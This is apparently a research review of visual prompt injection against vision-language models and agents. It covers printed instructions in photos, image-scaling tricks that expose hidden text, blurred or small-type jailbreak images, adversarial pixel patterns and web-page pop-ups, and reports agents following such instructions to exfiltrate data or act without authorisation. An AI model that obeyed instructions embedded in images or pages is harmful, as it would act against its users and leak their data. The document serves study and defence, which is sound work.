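CLIP classifies a picture from one summary position, which gathers information from all the patches. In the selected heads, the researchers made this position attend only to itself, so those heads could no longer pass it information about the lettering. The change required no retraining. On RTA-100, another set of photos with misleading labels, the average accuracy of five encoders rose from 55.1% to 71.7%. The encoder that improved most went from 53.4% to 76.2%, and the share of its answers that matched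 the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point.

The repair did much less for complete vision-language models. In these models, the researchers set the output of the selected heads to zero. On questions about pictures with misleading text, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 70.1% to 71.7%, while InternVL3.5-14B did not improve at all. One likely reason is that a vision-language model receives a vector for every patch, not just one summary, so information about the text can still reach it through many other routes. Liu, Ye and colleagues also tested only misleading labels. An encoder that is less likely to misidentify an object because of a label could still pass on a written instruction, such as a request for gift wrapping.

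### Larger models that obeyed and smaller ones that only read

Cheng and colleagues used printed instructions to tell vision-language models to give one of six answers. These included "sorry" and "unknown", which a model could not mistake a colour or a number for. When the researchers printed the answer word without the instruction around it, it had little effect. This is strong evidence that the models were following an instruction rather than misreading the object. In open image generators, by contrast, the word "hat" alone had about as much effect as a sentence.

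The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the six answers.

| Model family | Smaller versions | Larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B, 13B and 34B: at most 0.1% | 72B: 55.5% to 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: at most 0.3% | 72B: 79.5% to 91.7% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8B: at most 0.1% | 38B: 3.5% to 26.3%; 78B: 1.1% to 5.4% |
| Ovis2 | 8B: 9.1% to 26.7% | 16B: 25.4% to 56.1%; 34B: 5.9% to 24.6% |

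In the LLaVA and Qwen families, only the largest version obeyed the instruction in the picture. When the researchers asked each model to write out the instruction, the smaller models often did so word for word, so they could read it but did not act on it. Larger models did not always obey more, however. In the InternVL and Ovis families, the middle version obeyed most.

Whether a model obeys text in a picture depends partly on the answer the text demands. GPT-4o gave the demanded answer in 0.5% to 76.5% of trials, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5% to 66.5%. Both had their lowest rate when the demanded answer was "suicide", probably because their safety training discourages that reply.

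*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a small preliminary test. Zhu added a printed instruction to a picture of a tiger, then asked models what the picture showed. The instruction told them to greet the user instead of answering. Every model could report the printed text when asked, but only LLaVA with 72 billion parameters, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the greeting. The models that did not had 3 to 32 billion parameters. Zhu attributes this to larger models being generally better at following instructions.

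Together with SCAM, these results show that being misled by text in a picture and obeying it are separate weaknesses. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters fell 39 points when a sticky note in the picture had a misleading word on it, but the model almost never followed a printed instruction. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than 3 points with the notes, but it followed the instruction for "unknown" in about three quarters of trials. A developer who tests a model only with misleading labels could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

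### The same instruction as text and as a picture

Unlike these tests, *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions in a picture with the same instructions in ordinary text. It used 21 pairs of harmless, conflicting instructions. One pair asked for a reply in French and in German, and another for a sentence about a cat and about a dog. Others asked for uppercase and lowercase, or for two different single-word replies.

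They first gave six vision-language models one instruction at a time. All six followed it nearly every time, whether it came as text or as a picture of text. They then gave each model a pair of instructions together, one as text and one as an image. They varied which instruction went in the picture and which came first, and repeated everything five times, for 420 trials per model. The two instructions had the same framing and there was no system prompt, so neither had an advantage apart from its format. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which instruction each reply followed.

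All six models favored the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the text as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as likely. Kimi's ratio is imprecise because Kimi followed the picture only about once in 420 trials, so one or two more such replies would have cut the ratio by half or more. The direction of the effect is secure, though, and it can't be due to an inability to interpret the pictures, because the same models followed them when there was no competing text.

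The modality gap is this difference in how often a model follows the same instruction when it is given as text and as an image. Some researchers use the same term for a difference in accuracy. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared seven models on tasks presented as text and as images, and analysed more than 4,000 errors. With images, models made more calculation and formatting errors, but no more reasoning errors. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures. Accuracy fell considerably with photographs of what the words named, but much less with pictures of the written words. Reading text from an image therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, but the effect seems too small to explain why a model would follow an instruction many times more often as text than as an image.

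*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested models on statements that contradicted their training, presented either as text or as an image of the same text. Most models were slightly more likely to accept a statement when it came as an image. The LLaVA models favored text, and GPT-4o favored images on one dataset and text on the other. So the strong preference for text that Zhang and colleagues found applies to instructions but not to information in general.

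### Does training explain the gap?

Zhang and colleagues think the gap comes from how developers teach models to follow instructions. A base model, the result of the first and longest phase of training, mainly continues text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses. The requests are almost always text. When the training data includes a picture, the task is usually to describe it or answer questions about it, so the model gets little training in following instructions written inside pictures.

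If this is right, the gap should be small in base models and grow with instruction tuning. The researchers tested four open models before and after tuning. They gave each model a document containing a planted request to use a tool unrelated to the user's task. An attack counted as successful if the model called that tool.

| Model | Planted request as text: before tuning | After tuning | As an image: before tuning | After tuning |
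|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B fit the explanation very well. Tuning made them much more obedient to text and barely changed their obedience to images. The smallest Qwen model fits less clearly, because its obedience to images rose almost as much as its obedience to text. InternVL3.5-38B doesn't fit, since it already had a gap of nearly 48 points between the two before tuning. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as largely absent in base models, which is true of three of the four. A base model is also more likely to show no gap if it rarely calls tools.

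Their other test changed the training directly. They turned an existing collection of harmless text instructions into images and trained three open models to follow them. Afterwards, planted requests in images succeeded more often on all three models, by 13 to 19 points. This shows that teaching a model to take instructions from pictures makes it more vulnerable to visual prompt injection, even when the training data contains no attacks. It doesn't prove that a lack of such training caused the original gap, because the extra practice may also have made the models better at reading text in images.

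When the researchers read the documents aloud to two models that accept audio, the success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for one and from 50.5% to 15.8% for the other. The gap is therefore not specific to vision, which gives some independent support to the idea that it comes from the dominance of text in instruction tuning.

If the explanation is correct, the gap may not last. Developers want agents that can operate a computer by looking at its screen, and image editors that follow requests handwritten on a picture. Training either one could teach a model to sometimes treat words in pictures as instructions. Zhang and colleagues expect the gap to be much smaller in models trained this way. They note that this would weaken their defence, which relies on the gap by turning untrusted text into images before an agent reads it.

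### Commands inside a document

The conflict test used short instructions with nothing around them. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead placed commands inside long documents. It used 191 sources, such as research papers and sets of encyclopedia passages, each with a question answerable from it. Every source came in two versions with the same words, one as text and one as page images. The system prompt told the model to treat the source as untrusted, so following a command in the source went against the developer's instructions as well as the user's wishes.

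The model received three kinds of command: to answer and then append a short marker, to put the marker and the answer together in a set format, and to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. The table gives success rates for text and then for images.

| Model | Append a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
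| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

Putting the commands in images lowered their success rate in every case, often by a great deal. But Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer in 77.96% of image trials, and Gemini still obeyed about half of the milder commands. The two models are vulnerable to different commands, which an average over all three would hide. For four of the six models, replacement was the least successful command in images or tied for least, as one might expect of a command that leaves the user with no answer. The study doesn't establish why Qwen showed the opposite pattern.

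The Qwen result also weakens the idea that small models read instructions without obeying them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the previous generation, followed Cheng and colleagues' printed instructions in at most 0.3% of trials. Qwen3-VL-8B is nearly the same size but obeyed one kind of command most of the time, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. All six models in the newer study are among their developers' smaller or cheaper ones, so the study provides little evidence about the most capable models.

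The command's presentation also affected how often models obeyed it. When the researchers gave the command its own page and tied it to the user's question, the rate at which Qwen obeyed an image's command to append an ordinary phrase rose to 51.1%, and the gap between text and images was no longer significant for two of the three commands. Legibility and wording each changed some success rates by more than 25 points. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) also report that success varies with font size, viewing conditions and the model.

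An attacker who can try several commands succeeds more often. Liu, Xu and colleagues ranked a fixed set of commands on 30 sources, then used them on 60 others and counted a source as attacked if any of them worked. With eight attempts, Qwen's gap for appending shrank from 37 points to 3. Gemini's gap also largely closed for appending and formatting, but not for replacement, and GPT-5-nano kept a significant gap throughout. A low success rate for one command is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who can try others.

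### How to tell reading from obeying

A model that ignores a command in a picture may have read the command and not followed it, or it may have failed to read it. The difference matters because a better vision encoder would remove the protection in the second case but not in the first. Liu, Xu and colleagues studied the problem in several ways.

The first analysis covered the 46 sources that Qwen had answered perfectly in both formats. On these, Qwen obeyed the command to append a marker 72.4% of the time when the page was text and 3.4% when it was an image. It had read the pages well enough to answer correctly, so general trouble reading them probably doesn't explain the gap, though it might still have missed the line with the command.

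Gemini and GPT-5-nano often read commands in images without obeying them. In one test, the model had to copy out the passage without acting on it. In another, it had to name the kind of command and its exact target. Gemini copied 91.1% of the image commands to append a marker and correctly identified the same share, but carried out 37.8%. For replacement commands, it copied 95.6%, identified 98.9% and carried out none. GPT-5-nano copied and identified more than half of the appending and formatting commands in images and obeyed none of them.

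A poor result on the copying test is harder to interpret because the command can interfere with the test. When the researchers gave Qwen the replacement command as text and asked it to copy the passage, it obeyed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases, so it scored close to zero for copying even though it had clearly read the words.

Another test used optical character recognition to transcribe the page images, then gave Qwen the uncorrected transcript as text instead of the images. Even with recognition mistakes in the transcript, Qwen carried out 41.8% of its appending and formatting commands, compared with 1.1% in the images and 71.0% in the original text. Correcting the mistakes within the command helped Qwen reproduce the marker exactly, but it raised the share of commands that Qwen carried out by only about 3 points, too little to rule out chance.

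Finally, the researchers kept the page the same and changed what the user said about it. The user either permitted or prohibited the operation that the document requested, without restating it. With permission, Gemini carried out the image commands every time, and Qwen did so much more often than when the user prohibited them. Both models could evidently read what they needed from the page. GPT-5-nano also obeyed more often with permission, but it still obeyed images much less often than text, so difficulty reading images or acting on them may still be part of the reason.

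If the buyer says only "order a blue teapot", the card in the photo is an uninvited instruction. If the buyer adds "and follow any instructions from the seller", the same agent may well add the gift wrapping. The buyer has then given text in the picture some authority, perhaps without thinking about what else might be written there.

### Where the command sits inside the model

Qwen3-VL-8B has public weights, so Liu, Xu and colleagues could also change its internal vectors while it processed a document. They used a method called activation patching. They ran the model once on a page with a command and once on a page where a neutral description took the command's place. Then they calculated the difference between the two runs at the positions that held the command,

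δ = h_command − h_neutral

where h stands for the vectors at a chosen layer, and added δ to the neutral run. If those vectors carry the command, the model should now do something that nothing on its page asks for.

Adding δ made the model append, reformat or replace in some of the neutral runs, for both text and images, although the effect was weaker for images. Adding random vectors of the same size never did this, and neither did adding δ at other positions in the document. Subtracting δ from a run that contained a command stopped the model from obeying. This result is less informative, because a behaviour is easier to disrupt than to produce, and random vectors also often stopped the model from obeying image commands.

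The researchers found the cause of the weaker effect for images in further tests on 48 sources. They prevented every other position in the language model from drawing on the positions that held the command. Success at appending fell from 90.6% to zero for text, but only from 53.1% to 46.9% for images, so the model could still obey a command in an image without access to the command's own visual tokens. Success for images fell to zero only when the researchers blocked the whole page.

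The reason appears to be the vision encoder. It lets the patches of a page exchange information before the language model receives them, so a trace of the command ends up in tokens that cover other parts of the page. To check this, the researchers kept the command's tokens blocked and replaced the rest of the page's tokens with those from a page whose command named a different code. The model then gave the same replies as it did for that page, including its code. When the replacement tokens came from a page without a command, the model stopped obeying.

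In this model, a line of text reaches the language model through more than the visual tokens over it. Deleting those tokens after the encoder has processed the page would probably not remove an instruction, but covering the line in the picture beforehand should. The experiments used rendered pages and a single model, so they don't establish how far an instruction would spread through a photograph of a shelf.

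### Are pictures the weaker channel or the stronger one?

Much of the earlier research treats pictures as a weak point. In tests by Hou, Sun and colleagues, for example, most requests that image editors should have refused got past the safeguards when they appeared in the picture. But Zhang and colleagues, and Liu, Xu and colleagues, found that models obey instructions in pictures less than instructions given as text. Both findings can be true because refusing a harmful request and following an instruction are different behaviours. Zhang and colleagues argue that both behaviours are weaker for images.

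The chance that a model does what a picture requests can be written as

P(does it) = P(takes it as an instruction) × P(doesn't refuse, if taken as an instruction)

A model can follow harmful requests more often in images than in text, even if it is less likely to treat text in an image as an instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes 90% of text requests and 60% of image requests as instructions, and that it then refuses 90% of the harmful ones in text but only 50% in images. Harmful requests would succeed 9% of the time as text and 30% as images. Harmless requests, which the model has no reason to refuse, would succeed 90% of the time as text and 60% as images.

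In the tests by Hou and colleagues, nothing competed with the request in the picture, so the weaker safeguards could have their full effect. The card about gift wrapping, by contrast, competes with the buyer's written request, and safety training gives the agent no reason to refuse the instruction on the card.

Cheng and colleagues showed that an instruction in a picture can override what a user wanted, but not that it does so more easily than the same instruction would as text, which they didn't test. They concluded that models give instructions in pictures priority over the user's text, because large models gave the printed answer instead of answering the question, and several often still did so when the user's text also told them to ignore the text in the image. But that added request lowered almost every success rate for the printed instructions that had been above zero. When the printed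 answer was "sorry", the rate fell from 90.3% to 41.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 60.0% to 12.0% for GPT-4o, so in this test both models followed the user's text more often than the picture.

A model's response is harder to predict when the uninvited instruction is harmful, such as text on a card telling the agent to send the buyer's password to the seller. The model is less likely to treat the text as an instruction because it is in a picture, but may also be less likely to refuse it. In the document tests by Zhang and colleagues, the planted goals included retrieving a password and transferring money, as well as harmless errands like booking a hotel. The overall success rate of their fixed attacks did not rise for any of ten models when the document became an image. For those attacks, at least, the drop in obedience seems to have outweighed any drop in refusals.

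An attacker who can write in a listing's text description would therefore usually do better to put instructions there than in the photo. But some agents work from screenshots of the page, so they see the description as part of a picture too.

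## Can a picture carry an instruction that people do not notice?

The card about gift wrapping was plainly visible in the teapot photo, but a user can miss such a card because a shopping agent may go through dozens of listings that the user never opens. An attacker who expects someone to look at the picture needs an instruction that the model picks up and a person does not notice. Researchers have produced such pictures by exploiting the software that shrinks images, by making text small or blurred, and by making slight, calculated changes to the pixels.

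### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Software often shrinks a large picture before the model receives it, while the user still sees the full-sized version. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 article by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show an instruction when software shrinks them.

Shrinking turns many pixels into one. If a program reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. Its value is a weighted sum of the old values,

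y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the value of an old pixel and each w is its weight. Many methods give some pixels much more weight than others, and the simplest keeps one pixel and ignores the rest. A person looking at the original takes in the whole block, but a few of its pixels may determine what the model sees. The small picture can therefore contain letters that aren't apparent in the large one.

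The attack worked on the command-line tool, web interface and programming interface for Google's Gemini, on Google's Vertex AI Studio, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's product. Products shrink pictures in different ways, so the researchers had to work out each product's method and tailor the picture to it. The article doesn't report how often the attack succeeded.

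In the main demonstration, the researchers connected the Gemini command-line tool to Zapier, a service that links applications. A user uploaded a picture, and the tool showed no preview of the shrunken version. That version contained an instruction that led the agent to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The demonstration covers the last three stages, from reading the instruction to acting on it. It also depended on the Zapier connection's default configuration, which let the agent use every tool without asking the user.

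Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product has to transform a picture, the company says, it should show the user the version that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-sized original instead. Trail of Bits says that switching to a less vulnerable shrinking method isn't a reliable fix, because the attack isn't limited to the methods it tested. A preview does little for an agent that opens shop listings by itself, because nobody is looking at it. Trail of Bits thinks the strongest defence is a design in which text in a picture can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The article reports no response from Google or Genspark.

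### Small and blurred text

The full-sized picture can also contain text that is hard for a person to read. Balakrishnan and colleagues at the networking company Cisco tested how well such text works by turning 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on white. They varied the font size and blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded the pictures.

The researchers told the models to follow the instructions in the picture, so the experiment measured whether a model could read a request and whether it then refused. It didn't measure whether a model would obey text that its user hadn't mentioned. GPT-4o judged the replies. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues explain on Cisco's blog that a reply counted as a success if it gave any information that could help with the harmful purpose, even if it also included a warning.

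| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As ordinary text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Picture, medium type | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Picture, smallest type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Picture, medium type with heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Heavy blur cut Qwen's success rate by about half and Claude's almost to zero. GPT-4o's low figures are harder to interpret, because it rarely complied even when the type was clear. Small differences in the table mean little, since Qwen's rate on unblurred medium type fell from 48.2% to 43.4% when the researchers measured it again as the comparison for the degraded pictures.

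They also looked for a way to predict which pictures would work. An embedding model turned each picture and its original text into vectors of length 1, and they calculated the distance between the two:

d = ‖v_image − v_text‖

For vectors of length 1, d² = 2 − 2cos(v_image, v_text), so the distance d is another way of expressing the cosine used in CLIPScore. With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 for the smallest type to 1.090 for the largest, so the cosine rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. Success rates rose as the distance fell, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the embedding model and the target. But each correlation compares averages for twelve type sizes, so it is good evidence that the smallest sizes work worst and much weaker evidence that the distance can predict whether a particular picture will succeed.

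A correlation also doesn't show that reducing the distance would make an attack work. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested this in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*. They slightly changed the pixels of degraded pictures so that four openly available embedding models placed the pictures closer to the text they contained, and they calculated the changes without using the models under attack. On a selection of 50 requests, the attack's success rate against Claude rose from 0% to 28% for heavily blurred text, and its success rate against GPT-4o rose from 0% to 16% for text turned on its side.

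To find out why, they sorted the failures. With the smallest type, GPT-4o had failed to read 35 of the 50 requests and refused 10. After the change, the number it failed to read fell to 10, but it refused 28 and complied with only one. The text had become readable, but GPT-4o's safety training stopped most of the requests. For Claude and the sideways text, refusals fell from 27 to 19, which suggests the altered pixels can also make a model less likely to refuse.

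The gains for GPT-4o and Claude may be partly due to chance. Balakrishnan and Mendapara had picked requests that failed on both models in degraded form, so the success rates could only stay at zero or rise, and some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. They didn't select for failure on Mistral and Qwen. Across those two models and five kinds of degradation, the success rate rose in five cases and fell in the other five.

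SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* reports that the instructions were "too degraded for a human to read". On Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan and colleagues write that the changes make text readable to the model but not to people. This is plausible for very small or heavily blurred type but doubtful for the sideways text, which a person can read by tilting their head. Neither study asked anyone to read the pictures.

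### Patterns without letters

A picture can influence a model without containing any writing. The reply depends on the pixel values, so an attacker with access to the model's internals can work out which small changes to the picture would make a chosen reply more likely. The altered picture looks to a person like the original, perhaps with a little grain.

This idea was already well established in 2023. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) describes a study from that year in which Bagdasaryan and colleagues used such patterns to inject instructions into the open models LLaVA and PandaGPT. In the same year, Schlarmann and Hein used very small changes to images to make models put web addresses chosen by the attacker into captions. Bailey and colleagues controlled LLaVA's behaviour with what they called image hijacks, which succeeded at least 80% of the time.

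In more recent studies, researchers often calculate a single pattern to work with many questions, and report success rates of 60% to 80%. Liu and Lao argue that such figures can be misleading, because a picture may change a model's answer without delivering what the attacker wanted. For example, a pattern might make a model describe a photo of a dog as a collage of text fragments, when the attacker wanted the reply to include a particular web address.

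### A changed answer and a delivered message

To measure the two outcomes separately, Liu and Lao chose seven target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a false claim about an election. They calculated patterns for each phrase using groups of two, three or four open models, and used another network to transfer the patterns onto seven ordinary pictures. The same models then answered 15 harmless questions about each altered picture and its original, which gave 6,615 pairs of replies.

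A program compared the wording within each pair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, judged how much the content had changed and whether the new reply contained anything related to the target phrase.

| What counts as success | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording differs clearly from the original reply | 66.4% |
| The content differs substantially or completely | 46.6% |
| The reply contains any trace of the target | 0.756% |
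| The reply contains the target or something of the same kind | 0.287% |
| The reply contains the target word for word, or nearly so | 0.030% |

The last row represents two replies out of 6,615. For the same pictures and models, a study would report a success rate of 66.4% if it counted every changed answer, but less than 1% if it counted only answers with some trace of the attacker's target. Even if all 50 replies with a trace are among the changed ones, they make up only about one in 88 of them.

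The 66.4% average also doesn't represent any of the models. Three of them changed their wording in 98.6% to 100% of pairs, while the fourth, BLIP-2, never did. Without BLIP-2, about 99.5% of replies changed and 1.1% showed any trace of the target, so the gap remains. The wording test is easy to pass, too. All of one Qwen model's replies counted as changed, but the judge found a substantial difference in only 56.2% of them.

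The judge's verdicts may be wrong. Liu and Lao checked them against Claude Opus 4.7 and found substantial agreement, but Claude is another AI model, not a person. Such errors matter most for the faint traces, because it is much easier to decide whether a reply contains a given web address.

In one of the two exact deliveries, the user asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to extract the text from a screenshot of computer code. Its reply described a web browser and included the attacker's address. With a scanned bill, the target phrase was a request for a card number, but DeepSeek-VL instead invented an account number and bank details. Liu and Lao suggest that a target is more likely to get through when that kind of text already suits the picture. The tendency is loose, though, since a photo of a dog led to more traces than a screenshot of a web page, and a screenshot of a chat led to none.

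The target phrase most relevant to prompt injection was a command for a model to disregard its earlier instructions. No trace of it appeared in any of the 945 pairs that tested it. Its appearance would not have shown obedience, because the patterns were meant to make the model produce the phrase, not follow it. Producing the right words may still be enough to make an agent act if they form a request to use a tool, and in a pipeline, one model's output could become an instruction to the next. Liu and Lao tested neither possibility.

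Their low delivery rate applies to one method. They think transferring the patterns onto ordinary pictures erased much of the detail in the targets, which would explain why account numbers appeared in place of card numbers. They also didn't rescore the replies from earlier studies, many of which measured whether a model's safety training failed rather than whether it produced a chosen phrase. The experiment therefore shows how much the two measures can differ, but not how much any earlier figure was inflated.

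The strongest picture failed in a single attempt on GPT-4o, but that does not rule out better attacks. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that makes closed commercial models output sentences the attacker chose. The attack combines pixel changes with a very faint layer of text, so the picture does contain letters.

Some attackers don't need the model to produce an exact phrase. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, created pictures that steer the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers while the model still responds to what the picture shows. A teapot seller, for example, might want an agent to describe the teapot a little more favourably than it deserves. The attack succeeds if the description becomes more favourable. Counting exact phrases would miss that success,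 and counting every changed answer would include answers that became less favourable.

### Text that people can read and models cannot

The reverse mismatch also occurs. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures that each contain two overlaid phrases, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people typed whatever they could read, and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic transcribed the same pictures. A reading counted only if the whole phrase was correct.

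| Picture size and phrase | People | Models, asked to transcribe all text | Models, told about both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, outlined phrase | 99.7% | 80.3% to 98.7% | 94.0% to 99.7% |
| Large, shaded phrase | 96.3% | 0% | at most 1.0% |
| Small, outlined phrase | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small, shaded phrase | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% | 95.0% to 100% |

At the larger size, people read both phrases in 96.0% of the pictures, while the models almost never read the shaded one. Telling the models about the two layers and how to separate them led several to report a second phrase more often, but that phrase was usually wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from reporting an average of 1.09 phrases per picture to 1.99 without getting better at reading the shading. Some models picked up a few shaded letters and guessed the rest, but in most cases the second phrase they reported was unrelated to the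 real one.

Shrinking the pictures removed the thin outlines and left the shading, so the models read the phrase they had previously missed. As in the Trail of Bits attack, resizing changed the text the model received, but here a person could see both phrases in the larger picture. If a marketplace checked a photo with a model at one size and the buyer's agent received it at another, the agent could read a phrase that the check had missed.

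İncidelen and colleagues tested only one style of lettering, and their phrases were not instructions to an agent. They also asked people to write down all the text they could read. The results therefore show that people can read both phrases when asked to look for text, but someone glancing at a shop photo might notice less.

### When an editor redraws the picture

None of these experiments ran the picture through an image generator or editor before the model read it. Trail of Bits, Cisco's researchers, Liu and Lao, and İncidelen and colleagues all made their own files and gave them directly to the models, apart from any shrinking that was part of the test. The evidence therefore covers pictures that one system passes to another unchanged. The faint logos in the study by Sun, Hon and colleagues survived redrawing, but they contained no instruction.

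A picture designed to reveal text when it shrinks would probably not survive redrawing, because the effect depends on the exact values of particular pixels, and nothing leads an editor to reproduce them. Calculated patterns may be fragile for the same reason. In Liu and Lao's experiment, BLIP-2 halves the width and height of the pictures it receives by averaging every four pixels into one, which may have helped to erase the pattern. But Liu and Lao couldn't separate this effect from two other explanations: BLIP-2 compresses pictures much more than the other models do, and the patterns may never have suited it.

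An editor's effect on small or blurred text is harder to predict. The editor might smooth the text away as noise, copy it faithfully or redraw it as clear lettering that both people and models could read more easily.

If a seller hides an instruction in the original teapot photo, the marketplace's editor might remove it. The marketplace could instead add a pattern to the finished photo, so the pattern would only have to survive any processing between the marketplace and the buyer's agent.

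## What can such a picture make an agent do?

If the shopping agent follows the instruction on the card in the teapot photo, it still has to find and select the gift-wrapping option. Most experiments on pictures examine only the model's reply, but since 2025 several groups have given the model tools and checked what it did with them. The researchers nearly always prepared the picture or web page themselves, so their results cover whether the model reads, obeys and acts on the instruction, but not how the instruction got into the picture.

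### From a reply to an action

An agent's model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into an action. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for an agent that uses web pages. The software takes a screenshot, then lists and labels the buttons, links and other elements that the agent can use. The model receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request, and its reply includes a command, such as to click element 21. A program called a parser extracts this command and discards the rest of the reply. The software then looks up element 21 and clicks it.

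An attack can fail at any of these steps. If the model writes that it should add gift wrapping but gives no command in the expected format, nothing happens. If the shop lists its teapots in a different order when the page reloads, element 21 may be a different teapot.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons why it is harder to make an agent act than to change its answer. First, the picture has to compete with a real request from the user. Second, the model must name the right function and supply the right arguments in the right format, and a single spelling mistake can make the call fail.

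They compare this with image classifiers, which attackers have fooled for years. A classifier with K categories has only K possible outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible outputs of length L, so with 100,000 tokens and a length of 20 there are 10^100. The count exaggerates the difficulty, because most of those outputs are gibberish and a model trained to use tools routinely writes valid calls. But it helps explain why Liu and Lao's patterns changed most replies and almost never produced the exact target output.

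Some actions need much less precision. A click only requires the right label, and the attacker may only want the agent to pick one item over another. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), a user asked an agent to open the first playlist on a page, but one altered picture there made it open a promotional site instead.

That was a single demonstration. Han and colleagues later retested the attack behind it, along with another visual attack, and counted a success only if the browser carried out the intended action. Neither attack had an average success rate above 17.4%. Both targeted the model's output and did not account for labels changing between page loads.

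Han and colleagues designed an attack around the whole process, and it had an average success rate of 91.9% over 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site. They had full access to the agent's code and model while preparing the pictures, so the result applies to a very well-informed attacker. The attack made the agent select the attacker's item and click on it. That would be enough to make an agent choose a particular seller's teapot, but not to make it send a message to a stranger.

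An attacker may not need to give a robot a command, since misleading it about its surroundings can send it the wrong way. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* reports success rates above 80% for printed text placed in front of the camera on a real ground vehicle. Such a vehicle can't ignore all writing, because it has to follow real signs.

### Instructions on a web page

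*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, June 2025) was the first large test of visual prompt injection on agents that operate computers. It has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user asks for something harmless, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, and the page contains a visible instruction to do something else. The instruction is in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news pages, and in a message or an email on the other two. Anyone looking at the screen would probably notice it, but the researchers assumed that the user had left the agent to work alone.

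About a quarter of the instructions called for an unauthorized action, such as changing a file, and about a fifth called for private information. The rest called for both. The researchers ran the agents in a sandbox with invented files and accounts, so an agent could carry out the whole task without harming anyone.

The attempted rate is the share of cases in which the agent started on the attacker's task, and the success rate is the share in which it finished. Three language models classified each run from its record by majority vote. Their verdicts agreed with human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completed tasks.

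The table shows five of the eight agents, with the attempted rate first and the success rate second.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0.0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
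| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser only | 100% / 79.0% | 100% / 75.4% | 100% / 82.5% | 80.0% / 70.0% | 56.7% / 41.7% |

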